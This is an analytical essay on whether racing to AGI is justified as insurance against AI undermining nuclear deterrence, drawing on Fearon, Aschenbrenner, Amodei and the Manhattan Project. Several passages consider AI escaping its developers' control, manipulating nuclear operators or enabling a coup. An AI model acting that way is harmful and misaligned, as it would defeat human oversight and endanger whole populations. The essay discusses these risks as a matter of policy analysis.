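# Racing to AGI as insurance against the failure of nuclear deterrence

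## Why secure nuclear retaliation weakens the military case for racing to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary slightly. OpenAI, for example, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Many executives, officials and analysts, most of them American, believe their country must develop such systems before its rivals, especially China, because the first state to control them will be able to dominate the rest.

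The case for racing to AGI is mostly a claim about military power, and the states it concerns most have nuclear weapons. Since the early Cold War, these weapons have made it very hard for a strong state to conquer a weaker one that has them. If that stays true after AGI arrives, winning the race is worth much less than advocates of racing suppose, and losing it is less terrible.

### What racing is, and what it is supposed to win

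*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing if its actions on frontier AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before other actors. Under this definition, spending heavily on medical AI is not racing, but scrapping a safety-testing rule to avoid losing three months to China is. Racing therefore involves some loss of caution, and a racing state prioritizes avoiding anything that slows its own developers and slowing the other side's.

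The idea has had official backing in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced US policy circles, wrote that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

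Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions underneath the view:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Every other state's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- Some other actor is already racing, or soon will be.

A decisive strategic advantage, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014, is a lead sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". In the usual account of how AGI would produce one, AGI automates most labour, including that of scientists and engineers. Huge numbers of AI workers then speed up growth and invention, and the resulting economic and technological superiority turns into military superiority. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives examples of what people have in mind. A country with AGI could set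 the equivalent of a nation of geniuses to perfecting hypersonic missiles, fly millions of pilotless combat drones, and use a hundred million Alan Turings to attack its enemies' cyber defences.

Most of the fear of losing the race comes from the assumption that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. Without that advantage, a country that comes second misses out on some wealth and influence, as countries often do, and may catch up later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede in a footnote that losing would be much less horrifying if AI does not confer such an advantage, and they reserve the term "AGI Racing" for the case where it does. So it matters a great deal whether a country with a superior economy and technology could dominate a rival that can answer an invasion with nuclear weapons.

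### Deterrence and the secure second strike

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to do something because the likely harm to itself is too great or the outcome too uncertain. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. This ability depends less on the size of an arsenal than on whether it can survive an attack. A state with a hundred warheads on submarines that nobody can find is much safer than a state with a thousand bombs at three airfields, because a rival could destroy all the bombs in a morning and might be tempted to try.

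When two rivals each have a secure second strike against the other, they are in a state of mutual vulnerability, better known as mutual assured destruction. Neither can protect its cities from retaliation, so a large nuclear attack by either would be suicidal.

States protect their second-strike weapons by hiding, moving or armouring them, usually in some combination. Submarines are the best hiding place. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, a submarine on patrol can stay under for months, and everything from its propeller to its hull coating is designed to be quiet. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the non-profit 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew can detect the other boat. He added that one boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses just one has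 achieved little. Britain relies on submarines alone and always keeps at least one of its four at sea.

Russia and China also use road-mobile launchers, large trucks that carry nuclear missiles between hiding places in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. The United States has none, apparently because Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on the highway. It has a triad of submarines, bombers, and land-based missiles in hundreds of hardened silos. According to a U.S. Department of Defense handbook, the triad is meant to convince adversaries that they could not, under any circumstances, remove the American ability to respond.

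Silos are the weak point of a retaliatory force because they cannot move. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that a single missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. Leaders who expect such an attack may feel they have to fire first or lose their weapons, and Russia and the United States have for decades given this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. A second strike can therefore be more or less secure, and some ways of securing it are much more dangerous than others.

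Kristensen and Korda report that all nine nuclear-armed states give priority to keeping a nuclear arsenal. They estimate that the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States held almost 86 per cent of them, and China had roughly 620.

### Three ways to defeat retaliation

An attacker could take away a rival's second strike by destroying its weapons, cutting them off from the people who give the orders, or shooting down its missiles.

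Destroying the weapons requires a disarming first strike, also called a splendid first strike. The attacker has to locate every silo, bomber, mobile missile launcher and submarine at sea, then hit them all at nearly the same time, before any survivors can fire.

Cutting nuclear forces off from their leaders means disabling the command, control and communications network. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, described the American network as more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites that watch for launches, radars, buried command posts and radio links to forces in the field. Disabling such a network does not guarantee an attacker's safety, because some forces may retaliate without new orders. British submarine captains, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that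 the country has been destroyed, and it may tell them to fire.

A missile takes half an hour or less to fly between the United States and Russia or China. To shoot the missiles down in that time, a defender would have to find perhaps hundreds of objects travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, work out which are decoys, and hit the real ones.

A combination of methods could work even if no single method does. A cyberattack that delayed an enemy's orders by an hour would give an attacker more time to hunt launchers, and a modest missile shield would have fewer missiles to stop after a partly successful strike.

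Strategists disagree about how much of an enemy's arsenal a state would have to neutralise for the effort to be worthwhile. The dominant view among academics, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be close to worthless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American governments have long planned for damage limitation instead, on the principle that losing two cities is hugely different from losing twenty and therefore worth preparing for. Engineers can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on what losses a leader would accept, and for what.

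### From wrestling match to auction

The political scientist James Fearon gives the clearest account of how nuclear weapons changed contests between states, and of why AGI might not undo that change, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He starts with an argument from Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found deterrence theory. Schelling thought the bomb's size mattered less than the fact that a state could now wreck an enemy's cities without first beating its army. Before 1945, a country that had lost its army had lost the war, but a country with a secure second strike can still inflict a catastrophe on the winner.

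Fearon concludes that nuclear weapons turn intense conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches into auctions. In a wrestling match, the bigger, stronger and more skilful side wins, even if it cares less about the prize. In a nuclear crisis, the two sides instead bid by taking risks. A government might put its forces on alert, disperse its launchers or, in the extreme, use a single weapon. Each step raises the chance that events run out of control, and the side that will tolerate more of that danger prevails. Winter-Levy describes this as a "balance of nerves" replacing the balance of power.

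The auction analogy understates the harm a little, because both sides suffer if the bidding goes too far, whereas only the winner pays at an ordinary auction. But it shows why wealth and conventional strength give a state less of an advantage than they used to. The side that is losing on the battlefield can always raise its bid, and a government fighting for its own survival will usually bid higher than one fighting for an advantage abroad. Nuclear war is still possible. Fearon expects the danger to rise with how much both sides care about what is in dispute, and gives Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples.

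### North Korea

North Korea is the standard example. Fearon puts its population at less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Before nuclear weapons, a state in that position would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea now has around 60 assembled warheads, and nobody seriously proposes to invade it.

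North Korea's enemies also cannot easily coerce it. American superiority of every kind has failed to stop its nuclear programme, which is a clear test of leverage. PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Kim Jong Un toured plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons, days after ignoring President Trump's offer of a meeting.

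Nuclear weapons may have added less to North Korea's safety than the comparison of economies suggests. Nobody invaded the country in the half century between the Korean War armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006. It had a treaty with China, and Seoul lies so close to the border that even a conventional bombardment could do terrible damage. Still, North Korea is only the extreme case. The American economy is fifteen times the size of Russia's in Winter-Levy's rough comparison, yet Washington loses its leverage over Moscow on the matters Russian leaders care about most.

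### What the loser of an AGI race would keep

If one state reached AGI first and its economy grew to many times the size of its rivals', its position against a nuclear-armed rival would be roughly that of the United States against North Korea. It would be far richer and better armed, but still unable to capture its rival's capital. Fearon argues that even enormous AI-driven growth would bring no meaningful advantage in taking territory from such a rival, and that AGI could change this only by making a disarming strike work or by providing a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack. The argument covers everything from today's models to superintelligence, so it does not depend on AI progress stalling.

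A nuclear-armed state that lost the race to AGI would still lose power abroad. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear weapons protect only the interests for which a nuclear threat is believable. If the United States came second, it could still deter an invasion of American soil. It probably could not deter Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, because few people would believe that Washington would start a nuclear war over it. Such conflicts stay conventional, and a state with AGI could expect to win them, perhaps one after another. Fearon also acknowledges that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. This loss of power is serious for the losing government and may be disastrous for the people who live in the disputed places.

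Nuclear deterrence also protects countries unevenly. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Japan, for example, relies on an American promise to run nuclear risks on its behalf, which is less credible in a contest of resolve than a threat made in one's own defence. Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor such a promise.

A state with AGI might try to break its rivals through economic pressure, cyberattacks or propaganda, without having to overcome their nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy conceded to 80,000 Hours that new forms of power might make this possible, but pointed out that sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states. Humans ran those campaigns, so their record offers only limited reassurance about AGI. The better reply is that a state under unbearable pressure of any kind can still threaten to use its nuclear weapons.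 This reply fails only if the attacker can control the minds of the people who would make the threat. Fearon accepts that highly effective mind control would defeat the whole argument, but regards it as fanciful.

Subject to those limits, if mutual vulnerability survives AGI, a nuclear-armed state that loses the race gives up influence, and possibly some allies and territory at the margins, but keeps its independence and the time to catch up. This mostly removes the argument that a state must cut corners on safety to avoid subjugation. It does not affect other reasons to want AI quickly, such as curing diseases or increasing prosperity.

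But this argument holds only if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, and experts do not treat that as settled. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to break deterrence, while Goldstein and Salib say they are unsure. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could remove the protection that mutual vulnerability gives. A government could therefore accept the argument above and still worry about losing the race if deterrence fails. The remaining question is whether this uncertainty restores the case for racing.

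## The case for racing as insurance

A government can race to AGI as insurance in case nuclear deterrence fails, even if it doesn't expect that to happen. People insure their houses against fire for the same reason: they don't expect a fire, but they could not afford to rebuild after one.

If racing to AGI is treated as insurance, the cover is the expected loss from failed nuclear deterrence that racing would prevent. It grows with the size of the loss, the chance that deterrence fails, and the amount by which racing reduces the danger. The premium is the expected loss that racing adds, through loss of control of AI systems, war or other harms. Unlike a household's premium, which is a sum of money known in advance, a racing state's premium would mostly consist of added chances of other disasters, some of which would fall on countries that had no part in the decision.

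### The argument step by step

Nobody seems to have published the insurance argument in full. The version below is a reconstruction that joins claims different people have made separately, and puts them in their strongest form:

1. AGI might break nuclear deterrence, and nobody can rule this out today.
2. If it did, a state without comparable AI could not repair its deterrent in time.
3. The resulting loss of independence could be permanent.
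4. Racing makes that loss less likely.
5. The loss would be so great that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a high price.

A state should therefore race even if it believes that deterrence will probably hold.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to making this argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) considers the objection that a country facing an army of autonomous weapons could always threaten a nuclear response. He is not sure that it could, because powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that watch for launches. He allows that all of this may be infeasible, but concludes that "it seems too high stakes to take a risk".

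The claim that AGI could break deterrence is the easiest step to defend, because Fearon's reasons for thinking it unlikely do not make it impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but gives a further reason for humility. The paper compares people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might beat them. It also argues that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This second point is about AI escaping human control, so anyone who uses it to argue that AGI might break deterrence also has to take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. The argument for racing is also far stronger if AGI has a one-in-ten chance of breaking deterrence than if it has a one-in-a-million chance,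 and nobody can rule out either.

Nuclear forces take decades to replace, so whether a state could repair its deterrent in time depends on how much AI speeds up research. The US Navy expects its next missile submarines, the Columbia class, to serve into the 2080s. If AI sped up progress in undersea detection tenfold, a century of expected advances would arrive in a decade, well within the life of one submarine. A state with comparable AI could look for countermeasures at the same speed. Amodei argues that only states with comparably powerful AI will be able to defend against AI-designed weapons. In a footnote, he says that nuclear-armed democracies should strengthen their deterrents anyway, but should not assume this will be enough, since nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do.

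Countries recover from most defeats. Germany occupied Paris in 1940, but the city was free four years later. The insurance argument depends on defeat by a rival with AGI being harder to reverse. Amodei argues that each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. Aschenbrenner argues that robotic police and near-perfect surveillance could prevent the coups and revolts that have threatened dictators. Both arguments are plausible but uncertain. Rendall and his co-authors note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's own company, warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

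The most disputed step in the argument is the claim that these dangers justify racing. It holds only if a rival is heading for AGI and racing removes more danger from that rival than it provokes. A state that races and still loses gets no protection in return for its effort.

The last premise, about how much risk is acceptable, can justify almost any risk if the potential loss is large enough. According to a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but press on because each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The writer calls this the "suicide region" and wants the race stopped. In that account, governments treat defeat as certain if they hold back. The insurance argument concerns a defeat that probably will not happen, so it should justify much less risk.

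### What advocates of racing have said

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner made a stronger claim than the insurance argument needs. He wrote that the advantage from superintelligence would probably be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". He thought a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. Someone who believes this already expects deterrence to fail, so they do not need to think about insurance.

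Aschenbrenner's historical evidence is weak on the nuclear question. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with perhaps a 20- to 30-year lead in technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war shows only what better technology does in the kind of contest that Fearon compares to wrestling. Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, when defenders stopped a reported 99 per cent of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1 per cent that got through would have destroyed about three cities. He answers that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, but this is a forecast about an economy that does not exist yet.

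He did reason about China's motives like someone buying insurance. He wrote that he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence, but that if America and its allies lost the race, "we risk it all".

Aschenbrenner has since founded a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. Other writers who take AI's military potential seriously have tended to say less about nuclear weapons, and to be more cautious when they do. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead could grow once one side automates AI research. That side could use its better AI to interfere with its rivals' AI projects, then build an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually a military one. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls undermining mutual assured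 destruction "a high bar" but says several new weapons might clear it. The post opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI.

The best-known official proposal for such a project is the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners voted for. It calls for Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon to give items the project needs a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of lower-rated and civilian ones. The recommendation presents the goal as American leadership in AGI and does not mention nuclear deterrence.

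Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, argued from uncertainty. He told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume "we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is, and should not count on American intelligence agencies to notice in time. This is a reason to hedge against Chinese progress in AI, but it does not show what that progress would do to American submarines. Asked whether humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken said there were risks to confront, but that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His answer does not address the fear that neither government would control it.

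More recent statements have the same gap. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend. In insurance terms, this is a claim that the cover is worth the premium, made without supporting reasoning. The memorandum is about putting existing AI models into military use, however, where a mistake may be easier to reverse than it would be with AGI.

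The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team came closer to the insurance argument. The team called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk and preferred adopting an imperfect strategy now to waiting for a perfect one.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that the danger of a Chinese lead in AI is "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination. An advocate of racing as insurance can fairly reply that people insure houses without proof that they will burn down. But insurers do estimate how often houses burn, so an advocate who cannot show how AI would break deterrence still needs at least a rough estimate of how likely it is to do so.

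Amodei thinks falling behind is dangerous, but he does not conclude that a state should go as fast as it can. *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War Marines. But his main proposal is to deny China advanced chips, which would give democracies a lead that they could partly spend on caution. By September 2026, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly, while still warning against leaving AI to authoritarian powers. He still wants to slow China down, as a racing state would, but he also wants his own side to slow down. So a person can worry about the nuclear deterrent and refuse to gamble on it without favouring racing.

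### Why nuclear forces might only buy time

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the fullest defence of the idea that a nuclear state without good AI would eventually lose its protection. It begins with the Cold War, when intercontinental missiles, multiple warheads and hydrogen bombs all made attack easier but arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt. If the United States had acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines in service, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify. The Soviets, seeing this, would have been tempted to strike first. Superintelligence could create a similar gap by advancing one side's weapons research by years or decades at once.

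Even so, the essay does not predict a sudden disarming strike. A large technological lead might make one possible, but success would probably not be certain enough for a government to risk it. Missile defence is also slow and expensive to build. By the essay's figures, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. The Trump administration's optimistic estimate is that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, will take three years to build. Rivals could use those years to build more warheads or sabotage the shield.

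Deterrence therefore gives the weaker state time, and the outcome depends on what it can do with that time. A state with its own AI industry can find better hiding places for its weapons, harden its communications and invent new means of retaliation. These improvements make an attacker unsure again, which gives the state more time to improve, and the cycle repeats until the burst of invention slows down. A state with no AI industry has the same time but cannot use it, so its forces stay roughly as they were while its rival's weapons, defences and factories keep improving.

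The essay applies this reasoning to three groups of nuclear states, assuming that the United States leads:

| State | What it has | Could the United States undermine its deterrent? |
|---|---|---|
| China | About 600 warheads and its own AI industry | Probably not |
| Russia | A huge and varied arsenal, but almost no ability to compete in AI | Perhaps eventually, through economic decline and political collapse, unless China or another country supplies it with AI |
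| Smaller nuclear powers | Smaller and less varied forces, and usually more dependence on trade | Much more easily, by economic pressure or a disarming strike |

The verdict on Russia relies heavily on the fall of the Soviet Union, which the essay attributes partly to the cost of an arms race with a richer rival. The Soviet collapse is a doubtful precedent for losing a deterrent, because Russia inherited the weapons and kept its independence and its ability to destroy the United States through a decade of poverty and disorder. A similar collapse after AGI might still go differently if the rival had automated weapons ready to exploit it.

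In the discussion under the essay, its author adds that the lead an attacker needs depends on how much damage it will accept. A democracy would want to be nearly certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. An authoritarian government, or one that had automated its economy and no longer depended on its citizens' labour, might act with a smaller lead. If so, the United States would have less time to repair its deterrent when behind than China would. This strengthens the American case for insurance, but the argument rests on a guess about how Chinese leaders value Chinese lives.

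### Racing to keep a deterrent and racing to break one

If China could come second in the race to AGI and keep its deterrent because it has a strong AI industry, the United States probably could too, since it also has a strong AI industry, several times as many warheads and a better submarine fleet. To avoid being disarmed, a state needs AI good enough to protect its nuclear forces, which is easier than being first. Fear of losing the deterrent is therefore a reason to stay close to the frontier, but it is a reason to reach AGI first only if a small gap can quickly become a very large one, as Aschenbrenner expects.

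Racing to AGI is insurance only when it is defensive, meaning that the state races to avoid being disarmed. A state could also race so that it can disarm its rivals, or threaten to, but that requires a large lead and aims to gain something the state does not have now.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's model of the race shows why the difference matters. They set out the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two states each choose whether to race:

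- If neither races, each scores 3.
- If both race, each scores 2.
- If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

Each state scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. The score of 0 is the loss that a defensive state wants to insure against, and the score of 4 is the prize of dominating the other side. A state with no wish to dominate might value racing alone at 3 or less. It would still have a reason to race if its rival raced, but it would gain nothing by racing if it could be confident that the rival would hold back. Such a state should therefore be very interested in finding out what its rival is doing, while a state that wants the 4 should race either way.

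Advocates often combine the two aims. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win so decisively that China would have to accept a deal. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the only way to respond to autocratic threats is, at some level, to "match and outclass them militarily". They can argue that parity is too fragile, and that the surest way to avoid being disarmed is to be too far ahead for any rival to do it. This argument may be sincere, but it turns the defensive policy into the offensive one. Anthropic's *2028* recommends a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly to avoid a reckless neck-and-neck race. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of about that size could be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. A planner in Beijing who read both would find it hard to see the American lead as insurance. The research itself would not show that the policy was defensive either, since an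 AI system that looks for weaknesses in American submarines could probably look for weaknesses in Chinese ones.

### The atomic bomb as a hedge

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a government race to AGI. Kuiken mentioned it mainly as an example of how to contract with industry, but it is also the best historical example of racing as insurance.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made the clearest case for a hedge in a memorandum they wrote for the British government in March 1940. They argued that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be a counter-threat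 with a similar one. They did not know whether Germany was building a bomb, but they thought the possibility was reason enough for Britain to start work at once, even if it never intended to attack with its own.

German officials had concluded by 1942 that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and kept their nuclear research small. The Allies did not know this, and the American project grew to employ more than 120,000 people and cost about two billion dollars. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. Some doubt remained until April 1945, when Allied teams captured a small German experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. Germany surrendered in May. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

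Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project at Los Alamos in early 1944, left at the end of that year. In a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he explained that he had worked on the bomb only so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using one. When he learned that the Germans had given up, he had no reason to stay. Hardly anyone else left. He recalled that some of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan.

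This history can be read as supporting the insurance argument. In 1940 a German bomb was a real possibility, Germany had excellent physicists, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been a catastrophe. The hedge was reasonable on the evidence available. The later discovery that Germany had no bomb does not make it foolish, just as insuring a house is not foolish if the house never burns down. But the hedge might not have worked. Rotblat came to doubt that the threat of retaliation would have stopped Hitler, who might have used a bomb as his last act in the Berlin bunker.

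On the other reading, the project began as a hedge against Germany but did not slow down when that danger disappeared, because by then it had a huge workforce, a nearly finished product and other uses for it. Some of those uses predated the Strasbourg papers. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

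Both readings are right, since they concern different decisions. Starting the project in 1940 or 1942 was sensible as insurance against a German bomb. After November 1944 it no longer served that purpose, so continuing it needed a new justification. The war with Japan provided one, though historians still argue about it.

A government that races to AGI as insurance would find it harder to know when to stop. The Alsos mission could settle whether Germany was close to an atomic bomb by reading captured files in Strasbourg. No such files could prove that a future AI system will be unable to find submarines, so the fear that one will could keep a race going indefinitely. Governments can more easily find out whether their rivals are racing, although software is easier to hide than a uranium plant. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing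 to superintelligence.

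## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

A state that races to AGI might bring about its own ruin by provoking a rival, losing control of its AI, or starting a race that nobody else wanted. Fire insurance, by comparison, doesn't make a fire more likely, except perhaps by making the householder careless. Critics of racing have made this objection in several ways, some of which weaken the insurance argument more than others.

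### What makes winning valuable also makes racing dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act mainly to survive. They argue that the same assumptions that make racing look necessary also make it extremely dangerous.

They set strict conditions for a decisive advantage. AI would have to improve so fast that rivals could not keep up or step in before the leader got too far ahead, and it would have to defeat nuclear retaliation. This is the same future that worries a state racing as insurance.

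In that future, racing could start a war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack the project while it still could. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

- China does not grasp what superintelligence would mean. But then the United States has no rival to race against.
- The United States hides its progress. But a project that size would be very hard to hide from satellites and spies.
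- China expects to win. But this implies a race so close that neither side could spare any time for safety.

The United States gains no lasting lead from racing if Chinese spies can steal the AI. Better security could prevent the theft, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

The racing state could also lose control of the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it both more likely and worse, because very fast progress leaves little time to develop methods of control, and an AI that can defeat any army can defeat the army of the country that built it.

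Even if a superintelligence were obedient, winning the race could destroy the American democracy it was meant to protect. The people who controlled the system, whether they ran a company or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. Racing adds to this risk because a project that has to be fast and secret leaves little room for democratic oversight.

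The argument is aimed at people who are sure that superintelligence will be decisive, but it also matters to those who would race as insurance, who think only that it might be. It suggests that the benefits and harms of racing are largest in the same futures. If AI never threatens nuclear deterrence, racing protects the state from very little. If AI improves so fast that deterrence fails, racing might prevent a catastrophe, but that is also when it is most likely to cause one. Advocates therefore can't simply weigh a small chance of a terrible loss against a modest, steady burden. They have to show that racing would do more good than harm if deterrence fails, and by enough to make up for the harm it does in other futures. That harm includes the risk of war even if deterrence is safe, since China might attack out of a mistaken fear.

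### If AI could do anything

Fearon makes a different objection in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He compares some arguments about AGI to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. A country can protect its nuclear command network from hacking by AGI by cutting the network off from the outside world, but then perhaps AGI will brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. A country could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling small bombs into the enemy's cities, but then perhaps AGI will detect all smuggling.

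If we assume AGI could have any power that physics allows, no policy can protect against it. Fearon thinks the only rational response would be to try to destroy all AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get these powers first would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

The insurance argument requires an AI strong enough to find every submarine but weak enough for a constitution to restrain. If AGI's powers are modest, countermeasures will probably work and the state does not need to race, but if they are unlimited, nobody can safely hold them. An AI between these extremes is conceivable, since finding submarines is a fairly narrow technical problem and solving it would not give a president control of the courts. But an advocate who answers every countermeasure by imagining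 a cleverer AI will soon be describing one too powerful for anyone to hold safely.

An advocate could also reply that somebody will hold these powers, and that Washington would be less frightening than Beijing. Many people would agree, but the advocate would then be defending racing as a choice between two possible tyrannies, which is much less attractive than defending it as a way to stay free.

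Rendall and colleagues think that Fearon dismisses superintelligence too quickly. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This answers a neighbouring passage in which Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. It also helps the insurance argument because, if the reply is right, strategists' failure to describe how AI would disarm a nuclear state is only weak evidence that AI could not do it.

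However, the reply does not address Fearon's point about trust, which is that owning godlike AI would not make anyone safe even if such AI were possible.

### What the payoff tables show

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma that favours racing and revise its scores. First, they count the dangers of a race, which lowers the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Next, they argue that the winner may not be able to dominate anyone, because a small lead may not be enough and rivals can steal AI models or sabotage the leader. This lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. Finally, they add the benefits of cooperation, which raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

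| What happens | Advocates' view | Dangers counted | Prize reduced | Cooperation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The insurance argument still holds after the first two revisions. Once the prize has fallen to 3, a state whose rival races scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the state scores 3 either way. So racing never leaves it worse off, and leaves it better off if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning that it no longer beats restraint in every case. But a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers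 to put little weight on the numbers beyond their order.

The equal scores of 3 make racing look better than it is, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the dangers of racing only where both states race, but a state that races alone also takes risks with its AI. If it doesn't want to dominate, it should presumably score a little less than it would if neither state raced. Racing as insurance then leaves the state slightly worse off if its rival doesn't race, so it has to consider how likely its rival is to do so.

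The last revision makes a bigger difference because each state now scores 5 when neither races, which is more than either could get by racing alone. Each state does best by doing what its rival does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but are tempted to chase a hare if they think the others will.

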